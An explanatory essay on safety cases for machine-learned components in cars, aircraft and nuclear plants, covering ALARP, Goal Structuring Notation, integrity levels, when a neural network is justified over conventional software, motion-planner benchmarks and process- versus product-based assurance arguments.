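# Safety cases for machine-learned components: when conventional software assurance is an adequate comparison

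## What is a safety case, and how is conventional safety-critical software assured?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In Britain, a new defence, nuclear or rail system needs one before the authorities approve it. Official definitions differ only slightly. The British Standards Institution's *safety case* (2023), an entry in its vocabulary for automated vehicles, uses "acceptably safe", while the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* uses only "safe". The word "acceptably" matters because no machine that moves, heats or pressurises anything is free of danger, and someone has to decide how much danger is tolerable.

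*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, disasters that led to calls for operators to argue explicitly that their installations were safe. The theory came later, in the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of informal argument and made a written argument the core of the safety case. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, tells this history and notes that there is very little research on whether safety cases improve safety more than the same effort spent another way. The main study of the question relied on interviews and earlier literature.

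### Hazard, risk and "acceptably safe"

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For example, an automatic emergency brake stops a car when its sensors detect an imminent collision. One hazard is that the car carries on towards a pedestrian. Another is that it brakes hard when the motorway ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind. Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how bad that harm would be.

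Neither term has much to do with whether the system does what its designers wanted. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of an automated car that must get into the correct lane for a turn, which is a system requirement. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to speed up, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could always get into the correct lane and still violate the safety requirement.

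British law's test for how far a risk must be reduced is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator, takes the test from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. The owner must keep reducing the risk until the money, time and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a measure can be compulsory even when its costs exceed its benefits. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it spared five people bruised knees, but plainly not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150. There is no formula for cases between those extremes, and a risk that is ALARP will still sometimes lead to an accident.

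### The argument as a diagram

Researchers at York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. It gives each part of a safety argument its own shape. The parts below follow the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The emergency brake argument and its numbers are invented.

| Part | Shape | Content for the brake |
|---|---|---|
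| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | G1: The emergency brake is acceptably safe in the stated conditions |
| Context | Rounded box | C1: Paved roads, daylight, 10 to 60 km/h; a list of two hazards |
| Strategy (how sub-claims support a claim) | Parallelogram | S1: Deal with each hazard in turn |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A1: The hazard list is complete |
| Supporting goals | Rectangles | G2: The car fails to brake for fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in its path. G3: It brakes hard without cause less than once in a million hours |
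| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Sn1, under G2: results of track tests. Sn2, under G3: logs of road driving |

Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and those with hollow heads run from a claim or strategy to its context and assumptions. Loops are forbidden, so no claim can support itself. The diagram shows a critic which steps to challenge. For example, a critic can ask whether track tests with a dummy in good light establish G2, or whether A1 overlooks the case where the system releases the brakes while the driver is pressing the pedal. SCSC warn that writing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish its truth.

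### Why hardware fails at random and software does not

Some of the evidence for the brake would concern its hardware, such as valves that can corrode and connectors that can wear out. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but records of thousands of parts of the same kind give a failure rate that holds reasonably well for the next thousand. Engineers therefore treat such failures as random.

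Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that they come mainly from faults of specification or design (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010, *Software safety*). Such a fault is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure when particular inputs trigger it. Suppose the specification for a car's automatic brake requires the code to discard radar echoes from stationary objects, so that bridges and road signs do not set it off. Even if the code implements this flawlessly, every car with that code will ignore a fire engine parked across the lane. Fitting a new computer would not fix the problem. Under the definition that Khlaaf quotes from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar removes the cause of a systematic failure.

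Random and systematic failures need different defences. A second, identical computer protects against a burnt-out chip but not against the fire engine failure, because both computers run the same faulty rule. HSE's *Control systems* prescribes reliable parts, redundancy and fault detection against random failures. Against systematic failures, it prescribes a properly managed development process, along with independence and diversity between protective systems.

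Specifications deserve particular scrutiny. HSE analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems for *Out of control* (2003). FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that inadequate specification was the most common primary cause, at 44% of incidents, compared with 15% for design and implementation. The sample is small, covers more than software and dates from 1995, so the percentages are rough.

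### Integrity levels

The rigour a safety function needs depends on how much risk it has to remove. Suppose a chemical vessel would overpressurise once in ten years without protection, and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. An automatic shutdown valve must then fail less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding.

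| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (function in frequent or continuous use) | Probability of failure per demand (function needed at most once a year) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The valve falls in SIL 3. Carmakers use automotive levels (ASILs) from A to D, of which D is the strictest. They derive the level from how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver could control it. Aviation uses design assurance levels (DALs), of which A is the strictest. Habli and colleagues put the figure for DAL A software, whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, at 10⁻⁹ failures per flying hour, or one in roughly 114,000 years of flight.

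Nobody can measure such a rate before the software enters service. According to the same paper, statistical testing can generally demonstrate between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, which leaves a gap of at least five orders of magnitude. For software, the standards instead use the level to set how rigorous the development must be, and developers show that they followed the prescribed process. DO-178B, the predecessor of today's aviation standard, explicitly states that a software level does not imply a failure rate. Whether a good process reliably yields a good product is disputed.

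### The V-shaped process

Engineers usually draw that process as a V, with requirements and design down the left side, code at the bottom, and testing up the right side.

For the brake, the descent begins with the hazards. Engineers take a hazard, such as "the car carries on towards a pedestrian", and derive a safety requirement from it, for example that the system must command full braking within a fifth of a second once an obstacle lies inside the stopping distance. They assign the requirement an integrity level. Next they divide the work among the components. The radar reports distances, one program computes the stopping distance, and another commands the brakes. Each program then gets a detailed design, which programmers turn into code.

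On the way up, each stage of testing checks the work against the document at the same height on the other side. Unit tests compare a single program with its detailed design. At the higher integrity levels, developers must also show that these tests exercise every branch in the code, and sometimes every condition that can affect a branch. Integration tests check the assembled programs against the architecture, and system tests check the whole brake against the safety requirement. All of this is verification, which checks whether the system was built as specified. Validation checks whether the specified system is the right one to build, so it is the stage that might catch the fire engine problem, where the requirement itself is wrong. Throughout, developers keep a record linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

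Three standards recur in arguments about learned components:

- IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry; its second edition, from 2010, is current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects a third in early 2027.
- ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles and, according to ISO's *WD 26262-7.2*, applies to safety-related systems with electrical or electronic parts in series-production vehicles other than mopeds.
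- DO-178C governs the software in airborne systems.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is also a program, and the part that people write is short. The network consists of many small units. In a common design, each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number, called a weight, and adds up the results. It then passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For example, a unit with weights 0.8 and −0.5 turns the inputs 1 and 1 into 0.3, and the inputs 1 and 2 into zero, since their sum is −0.2. A pedestrian detector connects enough of these units to hold millions of weights. It takes in the pixels of a camera image and produces a score for "pedestrian".

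Nobody writes the weights. Developers collect images, people mark the pedestrians in them, and the weights start out as random numbers. A training program runs a batch of images through the network and computes a single number for how far the scores are from the marks. It then works out, for every weight, how steeply that error would rise or fall if the weight went up a little, and adjusts:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

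After many rounds, the error on the training images is small. The developers hope it is also small on images the network has never processed, and they check this with images they kept out of training.

When training ends, the developers can freeze the network's weights. The network then computes a fixed function, so the same pixels give the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Khlaaf's description of machine-learning models as non-deterministic fits a chatbot that picks its next word partly at random, but not a frozen pedestrian detector. The detector's mistakes look random only because no two images from the street are identical. Like conventional software, it will repeat a mistake when given the same input, in every car that uses those weights, until someone changes the network.

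The difference lies on the left arm of the V, where a conventional component has a written specification. A learned component has a set of training examples instead, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and the set is always incomplete because no one can collect every image a camera might produce. Between the examples, safety depends on assuming smoothness, which means that an input between two known ones should get a response between theirs. Networks can also learn rules that nobody intended. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A reviewer comparing the requirements with the code would have found nothing wrong, because neither mentioned snow.

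### The comparison in question

Should a learned component have to meet the assurance that engineers expect of conventional software, and can it?

On the first question, the ALARP guidance provides a starting presumption. HSE expect companies to follow recognised good practice, and anyone who wants to do something else must show that it controls the risk at least as well. If a technology is too new to have its own good practice, the company applies existing good practice as far as possible and then considers what more it can do. For machine-learned components, the obvious existing practice is conventional software assurance, and a collision harms a pedestrian just as much whether a bad weight or a bad line of code caused it. The presumption weakens if no one can write a conventional program that does the job, because the alternative to an imperfect learned braking system may then be a worse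 system or none.

The National Academies find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because their training discounts rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. Other researchers partly blame the standards. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) argues that conventional safety standards neglect what is distinctive about learned software. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) say that assessment methods based on design documents or code are ill-suited to components that learn from data. The researchers propose their own methods in both papers, so they have some reason to emphasize the mismatch. Even if the mismatch is real, other evidence may provide the confidence that the standards aim for, or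 that confidence may be unattainable for a neural network.

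## When is a learned component justified instead of conventional software?

*Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) outlines a safety argument for neural networks in Goal Structuring Notation. The argument's top claim is that the network is acceptably safe for a specified function. A context box near that claim restricts networks to problems where conventional software or other systems "cannot provide the desired advantages".

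Because the condition is part of the context, the rest of the argument holds only where the condition does. Even for a network with excellent test results, the argument would fail if an ordinary program could have done the same job. The condition is weak because Kurd and Kelly do not list which "advantages" count, so a company could point to lower development costs and declare it met. When they wrote, networks in safety-related work mostly gave advice to people, because nobody had produced a convincing argument for a larger role. Justifying a network that controls a car's brakes would take a more precise test.

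### The decision gate

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reviewed each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 and added one at the start of development, which they call a decision gate. Developers must assess whether a safety requirement needs a learned component or whether a programmed one can acceptably meet it. If a program can, "programming shall be used rather than ML". Their reasons are that machine learning is immature, learned components lack specifications, and people cannot readily interpret a trained network. They base the choice on whether engineers can specify the safety requirement completely.

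To specify the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", someone would have to write down conditions that every pedestrian meets and nothing else does. A standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this description excludes a person in a wheelchair and a person whose head is behind a road sign. Nearly every pedestrian is "less than 8 feet tall", but so is a postbox. Adding more conditions does not solve the problem, because a camera delivers pixels, and "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" is.

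According to Salay and Czarnecki, engineers should use conventional software for a requirement such as "detect obstacles within 10 metres", because they can state it precisely. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) can detect something solid 7 metres ahead without anyone having to define what it is.

### Making the learned part smaller

Developers who face a requirement like pedestrian detection can still reduce how much of the work they give to a network, for instance by splitting the component. If it has to detect obstacles and recognise pedestrians, they can program the obstacle detection and train a network only for the recognition. Salay and Czarnecki also note that the rigour is needed only for outputs that affect safety. For example, if an object detector draws a box around each object and names it, but the brakes depend only on the box, a wrong name does no harm.

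The other way is to replace the requirement with a stronger, more cautious one that engineers can specify. For example, a car that stops for every obstacle also stops for every pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki allow this when the car remains acceptably useful. They note that it fails when the car can't avoid hitting either a person or a dustbin, because the car must then tell them apart.

Requiring an emergency brake to stop for every obstacle makes it less likely to miss a pedestrian but more likely to brake hard on a clear motorway, because a drifting plastic bag is also an obstacle. The radar rule that ignored the parked fire engine was meant to prevent such false alarms. The car needs to detect obstacles worth braking for, and defining those brings back much of the difficulty of defining "pedestrian". The stricter requirement works well in a car park at 10 km/h, where a needless stop does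 almost no harm, but at 110 km/h it may be worse than the original. Whether a requirement can pass the gate therefore depends on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, take splitting further and would keep safety functions conventional wherever possible, using AI to improve performance. In their example, a car uses a network for adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings to make driving smoother. Collision avoidance relies on lidar or radar with simple rules, and lane keeping relies on a cable buried in the road. When the network fails, the safety function intervenes, so the failure makes the car less reliable but doesn't cause an accident.

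This argument is persuasive for a machine that can always switch to a safe state, such as a reactor that shuts down. It is less persuasive for the car, because somebody would have to bury a cable under every road and an emergency stop in fast traffic is itself dangerous.

### Other reasons to use a network

Whether engineers can specify a function completely cannot be the only test, because a network may still need less memory or run faster than conventional software. Researchers have trained small networks to replace the very large table of precomputed advice in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) timed their driving network at 14 milliseconds per decision, compared with 104 for a leading rule-based program. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.25 metres in those 90 milliseconds. A faster computer might remove the speed advantage, so developers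 who rely on it should show that they considered one.

The most important advantage is a lower risk of harm. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) says in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, that some AI applications enable safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve, and that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations. Together, these claims amount to a stricter version of Kurd and Kelly's condition, because the advantage must be in safety. EASA does not name the applications that enable these improvements.

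The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States advise using technology that is as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse how it fails (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, 2024). They warn that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system, and that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so grave that using AI would be very hard to justify. But they also describe a case in favour of AI. Workers handle radioactive material in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. If an AI system did the handling, the risk of it damaging the cabinet might be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers would avoid.

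Another of the regulators' examples shows that needless stops can affect safety as well as reliability. Suppose an AI system analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor, so the reactor's protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. The AI system adds risk even though it is outside the safety function, because every extra demand is another chance for the protection to fail.

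The ALARP duty can require an owner to choose a conventional program over a network, or to add a network. If the program would leave less risk, the owner must use it unless the extra cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If adding a network would prevent accidents that the program cannot, the owner must add it, with the same exception. Kindermann (2025) heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, he expects that after an accident today, people would ask why he had taken the risk of using AI. He thinks that at some point in the future he might have to defend not having used it.

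That point may come sooner in some cases than in others, depending on how well engineers can establish the two risks. A network's risk is usually harder to establish. An estimated benefit creates a duty to act only if the estimate is good enough to rely on. Otherwise the owner may be replacing a known risk with a larger unknown one.

### A comparison: planning a car's path

Motion planning allows an unusually direct comparison between learned components and conventional software. A planner takes the positions and speeds of nearby road users, along with a map, and works out where the car should go over the next few seconds. No one has a complete specification of good driving, which is a reason to use a neural network but is not sufficient on its own.

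Researchers compare planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from about 1,300 hours of real driving. Each test lasts 15 seconds, and the planner controls one car. The score for a test is:

score = penalties × weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort

The four weights are in the ratio 5:5:4:2. A car that achieves 90% on progress and 100% on the rest scores 97 out of 100. If it causes a collision with another vehicle, its score is multiplied by zero. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner's car by following simple rules for keeping their distance.

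*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduces a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed, which scored about 20 points more than the best purely learned planner in the study. PDM-Closed takes the centre line of the lane and generates 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three sideways positions. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps going at their present velocity, and picks the one with the best score. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes. The older car-following rule on which it builds, which dates from 2000, also beat every purely learned planner.

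Learned planners have since caught up on the total score. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL by reinforcement learning, in which a network practises in simulation and receives a numerical reward for good driving. Their standard version came within two points of PDM-Closed. A second version, with its reward matched to nuPlan's scoring, beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combined PDM-Closed with a network-based planner and did better still. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested sixteen rule-based planners assembled from textbook methods. The best of them on nuPlan was a "lattice" planner, which generates many smooth paths around the route and picks the collision-free one with the lowest penalty.

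The table gives average scores on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan tests.

| Planner | Type | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN, tested by Dauner and colleagues | Learned | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed, from Dauner and colleagues | Rules | 93 | 92 |
| CaRL, standard, from Jaeger and colleagues | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL, matched to the score, from Jaeger and colleagues | Learned | 93.9 | 93.1 |
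| Lattice planner, from Look | Rules | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Mosaic, from Le Large and colleagues | Both | 95.6 | 94.2 |

CaRL is atypical among learned planners. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports a score of 82.6 in reactive traffic for a new network that outperforms most competing learned planners but still scores well below the rule-based planner from 2023.

The total score is the wrong measure for a safety case. The version of CaRL that beat PDM-Closed overall scored slightly lower on avoiding at-fault collisions in replayed traffic, with 97.2 against 98.1. It made up the difference mainly by making more progress along the route. An engineer choosing a planner on safety grounds would have reason to prefer PDM-Closed, despite its lower total.

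Mosaic's results support the same conclusion. Its two planners each propose a path, and a conventional check rejects any path it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds. If the check rejects both, the car brakes hard in a straight line. Each planner alone caused 25 collisions over the test set, while Mosaic caused 16. Le Large and colleagues attribute the safer driving to the shared check, and the higher total score to choosing between the planners at each step. The network contributed to performance, much as Winther and Fredriksen recommend.

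However, these scores are weak evidence of how a planner handles hard situations. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), Val14 consists mostly of basic driving. In reactive traffic, the simulated drivers also follow crude rules that may suit a rule-based planner. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced these drivers with a network trained to drive more like people. On a set of difficult tests, PDM-Closed's score then fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while the score of Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On randomly chosen tests, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, by 90.6 to 88.5.

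The reversal on the difficult tests is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Those tests were chosen because PDM-Closed did worst on them, which biases the comparison against it. The new simulated drivers are also diffusion networks, like the planner that gained.

A further limitation is that nuPlan gives every planner the true position of every object. Look removed this help in a second experiment, using HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images. UniAD, a driving system made of networks, processed the images, and Look replaced only its learned planner, trying sixteen textbook planners in its place. The best of them raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100 and hit a stationary car 13 times in 80 tests, against 31 for UniAD's own planner. Part of that gain may come from picking the best of sixteen, and seven did worse than UniAD's own. There was no improvement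 against cars that steered straight at the vehicle. One fully learned system scored 44.9 on the same tests. None of these scores would justify putting a car on the road.

Even so, the experiment shows the value of separating perception from planning. UniAD's perception has to recognise cars and people in images, a task nobody can specify. Its planner doesn't have to do this. In 31 of the 182 runs that ended with UniAD hitting a car, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception. The lack of a complete specification was therefore a poor guide to whether planning needed a network. This result supports Salay and Czarnecki's wording of the gate, under which a program only has to be acceptable, more than the criterion they use to apply it.

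### When AI writes the conventional program

AI can also write conventional software, which is software that people or tools program from a written specification. The AI is used only during development, so the car carries just the finished code, which reviewers can read, test and trace to its requirements. An AI system can also write a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. A conventional program called a proof checker then confirms each step, so the engineers do not have to trust the AI.

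EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should need approval in proportion to the risk. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC similarly distinguish AI that helps design safety systems from AI that operates them, because engineers have time to check a design before they build it. They add that the checking must be robust, since an undetected error could seriously affect safety.

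The hard part is keeping the code, the tests and the formal specification independent. If one AI system writes all three, the same misunderstanding can appear in each, and every check will still pass. EASA gives no example of AI-written flight software and no figure for the cost of verifying it, so it is uncertain how much money AI saves in safety-critical work. AI reduces the cost of writing code, but the V-shaped process also involves a great deal of other work.

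The saving matters most for functions like path planning, where written rules work but many are needed. Jaeger and colleagues argue that rule-based planners need special rules for each complex situation and so are unlikely to cope with the endless variety of rare ones. In their example from CARLA, another driving simulator, a rule-based planner beat CaRL by 73 points to 64, but it had special rules for some of the situations and received advance notice of which type was coming. If AI can write and revise such rules with little effort, the objection is weaker, but engineers still have to verify each new rule and how it interacts with all the others.

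Lowering the cost of writing code does not help with pedestrian recognition, because an AI system programming a detector lacks a specification just as a human programmer does. It can either write rules that miss the person in the wheelchair or train a network. A proof would not have exposed the radar fault either, since that code met its specification.

### Making the decision for one function

Suppose a company is designing an automated car for town streets with a 50 km/h speed limit, and wants it to avoid hitting pedestrians. The injury and cost figures below are invented.

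1. **Write the requirement in terms of harm.** The car must not hit people who are in its path or who step into it. The second half is the harder one. If the car takes a fifth of a second to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 15 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only 6 metres from 30 km/h. It can avoid a person who steps off the kerb 10 metres ahead only if it has already slowed down.

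2. **Program what can be specified.** "Brake for any object above a certain size in the car's path and within its stopping distance" needs lidar and arithmetic. It covers people who are already in the road. The company measures how often the car stops for plastic bags, and in slow traffic it may find the rate tolerable.

3. **Try to strengthen the rest.** The car could slow to 30 km/h whenever anything stands within a metre of the kerb. That would protect every pedestrian there, but streets are lined with bins and lamp posts, so the car would crawl nearly everywhere. The company rejects the rule as unusable. What remains is to distinguish people at the kerb from street furniture, which nobody can specify in full, and this is the part for a network.

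4. **Limit what the network can do.** Its output can make the car slow gently to 30 km/h. It cannot release the programmed brake or trigger an emergency stop. If the network misses a pedestrian, the car is no worse off than it would have been without a network. If it mistakes a bin for a person, the following driver has to slow down a little. The company still counts these false alarms, because enough of them will cause some rear-end collisions.

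5. **Compare the risks with and without it.** Trials suggest that the network would prevent between 5 and 20 serious injuries a year across the fleet, cause about two minor collisions and cost £1 million a year. Even the low end of that range is a clear gain at a cost that is hard to call grossly disproportionate, so under ALARP the company would struggle to defend leaving the network out. If the range ran from 20 injuries prevented to 5 caused, the company could not yet claim a benefit and should gather more evidence first.

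The company then records the outcome and the alternatives it rejected in the context of its safety case, and it has to revisit the decision later. For example, a thermal camera might make it practical to program the car to slow for anything warm near the kerb, although the car would sometimes slow needlessly for dogs. If that rule protected pedestrians as well as the network did, the network would no longer be justified.

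## How do process-based and product-based safety arguments differ?

Once a company has justified using a network, it still has to argue that the network is safe enough. Suppose a carmaker claims that its pedestrian detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in the car's path. It can support this with a process-based argument, that the software is safe because its developers followed a prescribed process, or with a product-based argument, which relies on evidence about how the finished software behaves. The table gives an example of each, with invented details.

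| | Process-based argument | Product-based argument |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Records show that the team collected images according to a plan, two people marked every pedestrian, a reviewer checked the training program, and an independent team ran the required tests | The finished network missed 12 of 20,000 pedestrians in new images, and engineers traced 9 of the misses to low sun |
| What the evidence supports directly | The team worked carefully | This network found nearly everyone in these images |
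| Step left unsupported | Careful work produced a network that finds people | The network will do as well on the road |

Both arguments can use the same tests as evidence. The process-based argument relies on the fact that the team ran them, while the product-based argument relies on the results. A careful team could still build a detector that recognises pedestrians partly by the crossing stripes under their feet. The process records would not reveal this, but the test results would if some of the images showed people crossing the road where there were no stripes.

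The unsupported step in the product-based argument holds only if the test images resemble what the car will encounter, nobody used them for training, and the network in the car is the one the engineers tested. The last two conditions concern how the team worked, so the product-based argument also depends on the process.

Guerra and Sheridan (2014), who assess software for British nuclear operators, write in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* that process-based arguments work well in stable fields where people agree on best practice. They report common complaints that such arguments discourage new methods and count against good systems whose makers followed an older standard. Machine learning had little settled practice when Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* that developers of autonomous systems could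 hardly rely on standards alone.

### The inductive gap

Conventional standards accept records of a rigorous process as evidence that software meets a target failure rate, such as one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Habli and colleagues call the distance between the records and the failure rate a "large inductive gap": the records make it more likely that the software meets the target, but they are far from showing that it does. The software engineer can tell the system's designers only that the team did the prescribed work, which Habli and colleagues consider "of little relevance" to the safety of the whole system.

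The two ends of the gap also involve different kinds of uncertainty. A failure rate describes chance, such as how many pedestrians out of 1,000 the detector will miss, while confidence describes how sure the engineers are that the rate is below, say, 1 in 1,000. Two detectors might both miss 1 pedestrian in 2,000, even though engineers have tested one thoroughly and the other hardly at all. Testing the second one more would make the engineers surer of its failure rate, but would not lower that rate unless they changed the detector as a result.

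When engineers respond to a demanding failure-rate target with stricter reviews, they are using evidence of how well they understand the software to support a claim about its probability of failure. Habli and colleagues accept this substitution because nobody can measure very low failure rates in advance, but they object to leaving it unexplained. They propose a product-based argument to explain why the evidence gives enough confidence for the required rate.

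Their example is an air-to-air missile that must not launch prematurely. The argument goes as follows:

1. The hazard analysis sets a target of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the software's part in a premature launch.
2. The designers lower the chance of failure by using two differently built versions of the interlock software. Each version can then have a less demanding target, as long as the two are unlikely to fail together.
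3. Once the design offers no further way to reduce the chance of failure, the argument turns to confidence. Tests and a mathematical analysis of each version support the claim that it is free of the hazardous failures on the engineers' list.
4. The engineers judge whether this confidence is high enough for the target that each version still has to meet.

A carmaker could argue in the same way. Suppose a camera network and a programmed lidar rule each miss 1 pedestrian in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. But if fog causes every miss by both, the pair still misses 1 in 100. The engineers therefore have to argue both that each sensor is reliable and that their misses are independent.

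The fourth step still depends on judgement. Habli and colleagues concede that any assessment of confidence will be subjective, and they have no formula for converting it into a failure rate. But the gap is narrower because the claims are now about the missile's hazards rather than the team's diligence, and a critic can tell which judgement to dispute.

### Kurd and Kelly's four criteria

Product-based arguments for neural networks need claims about what a network does. Kurd and Kelly propose four such claims as criteria, and they consider a network that satisfies them "acceptably safe". Their standard is narrower than acceptability under ALARP, because the criteria leave out the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it. Meeting the criteria can support a claim about the network but cannot show whether the whole car is safe enough.

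The network must first map inputs to outputs as its developers intended. A pedestrian detector has no complete specification to check this against. Kurd and Kelly allow a network to cover only part of the desired function if engineers have identified and dealt with the hazards of that part. A carmaker might claim only that its network recognises upright adults in daylight. Something else would then have to protect children, wheelchair users and everyone out after dark.

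Next, the network's behaviour must be predictable and repeatable. Kurd and Kelly suggest allowing learning during development but not in service, because a network that adapts to new examples can forget old ones. Freezing the weights prevents forgetting between updates, but the problem returns when the carmaker retrains the network. The new version may find more cyclists but miss some people whom the old version detected. Engineers would have to compare the two versions case by case to notice this, because average performance could still improve.

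The criterion on faulty inputs requires the network to tolerate inputs outside the set its developers specified, either by detecting and suppressing them or by ensuring that its response to them is safe. Kurd and Kelly make this criterion optional because some applications can guarantee clean inputs. A car's camera can't guarantee them, because mud can cover the lens. Muddy images are easy to class as faulty, but it is harder to say whether an image of a pedestrian in a carnival costume falls inside the specified set.

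Finally, the network must not create hazardous outputs, whatever its input. Kurd and Kelly define a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or a target function, and they suggest monitors or limits on the output. This suits a network that controls something. If a steering command of more than 5 degrees is dangerous at motorway speed, a simple program can reduce any larger command to 5 degrees. Such monitors and limits don't help with a detector, whose most dangerous output is "no pedestrian". That output is also correct most of the time, so no limit can exclude it.

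The detector's safety argument therefore depends almost entirely on correct mapping, the criterion for which Kurd and Kelly reject the easiest kind of evidence.

### Looking inside the network

An engineer can study a network from outside by changing its inputs and observing the outputs. Kurd and Kelly think that establishing correct mapping also requires analysing the units and weights to work out what function they compute. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried, but an analysis of the function could rule out a whole class of failures and help identify hazards that nobody had thought to test for. Kurd and Kelly note that analysis is difficult for conventional software too, but there the code describes the behaviour in full, while in a typical network the behaviour is spread across the weights.

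Their later work proposed a hybrid network built from rules to avoid this problem. Experts first write down what they know as rules, such as "if an object is less than 15 metres ahead and getting closer, brake". An algorithm turns each rule into units and weights, which training then adjusts to fit the data. Another algorithm converts the trained network back into rules that engineers can check for hazards. If training had removed the condition "and getting closer", they would notice that the car now brakes even when a nearby vehicle is pulling away. They could then restore the condition and retrain the network.

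A hybrid network can be analysed because its structure corresponds to rules from the start. Starting from rules also limits what the network can do, because experts can write initial rules about distance and closing speed but not about the pixels that make up a person. Hybrid networks therefore offer the analysis Kurd and Kelly want mainly for problems that people can already describe quite well, where conventional software is also most likely to be adequate.

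For large networks, the nearest equivalent is mechanistic interpretability, research into what the parts of a trained network represent and how they produce its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, covers its use for monitoring and steering models and editing what they know. The survey discusses how to combine interpretability evidence with tests of behaviour, and does not present it as a replacement for them. It also proposes a framework for evaluating claims about a model's internals, which suggests that researchers have not yet agreed on when such a claim is well established.

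Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) report the same limit in aviation in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study of a network that helps steer an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. They report that engineers cannot always identify parts of a network and trace them back to requirements. Networks of this kind therefore still do not meet Kurd and Kelly's demand for an account of the whole function.

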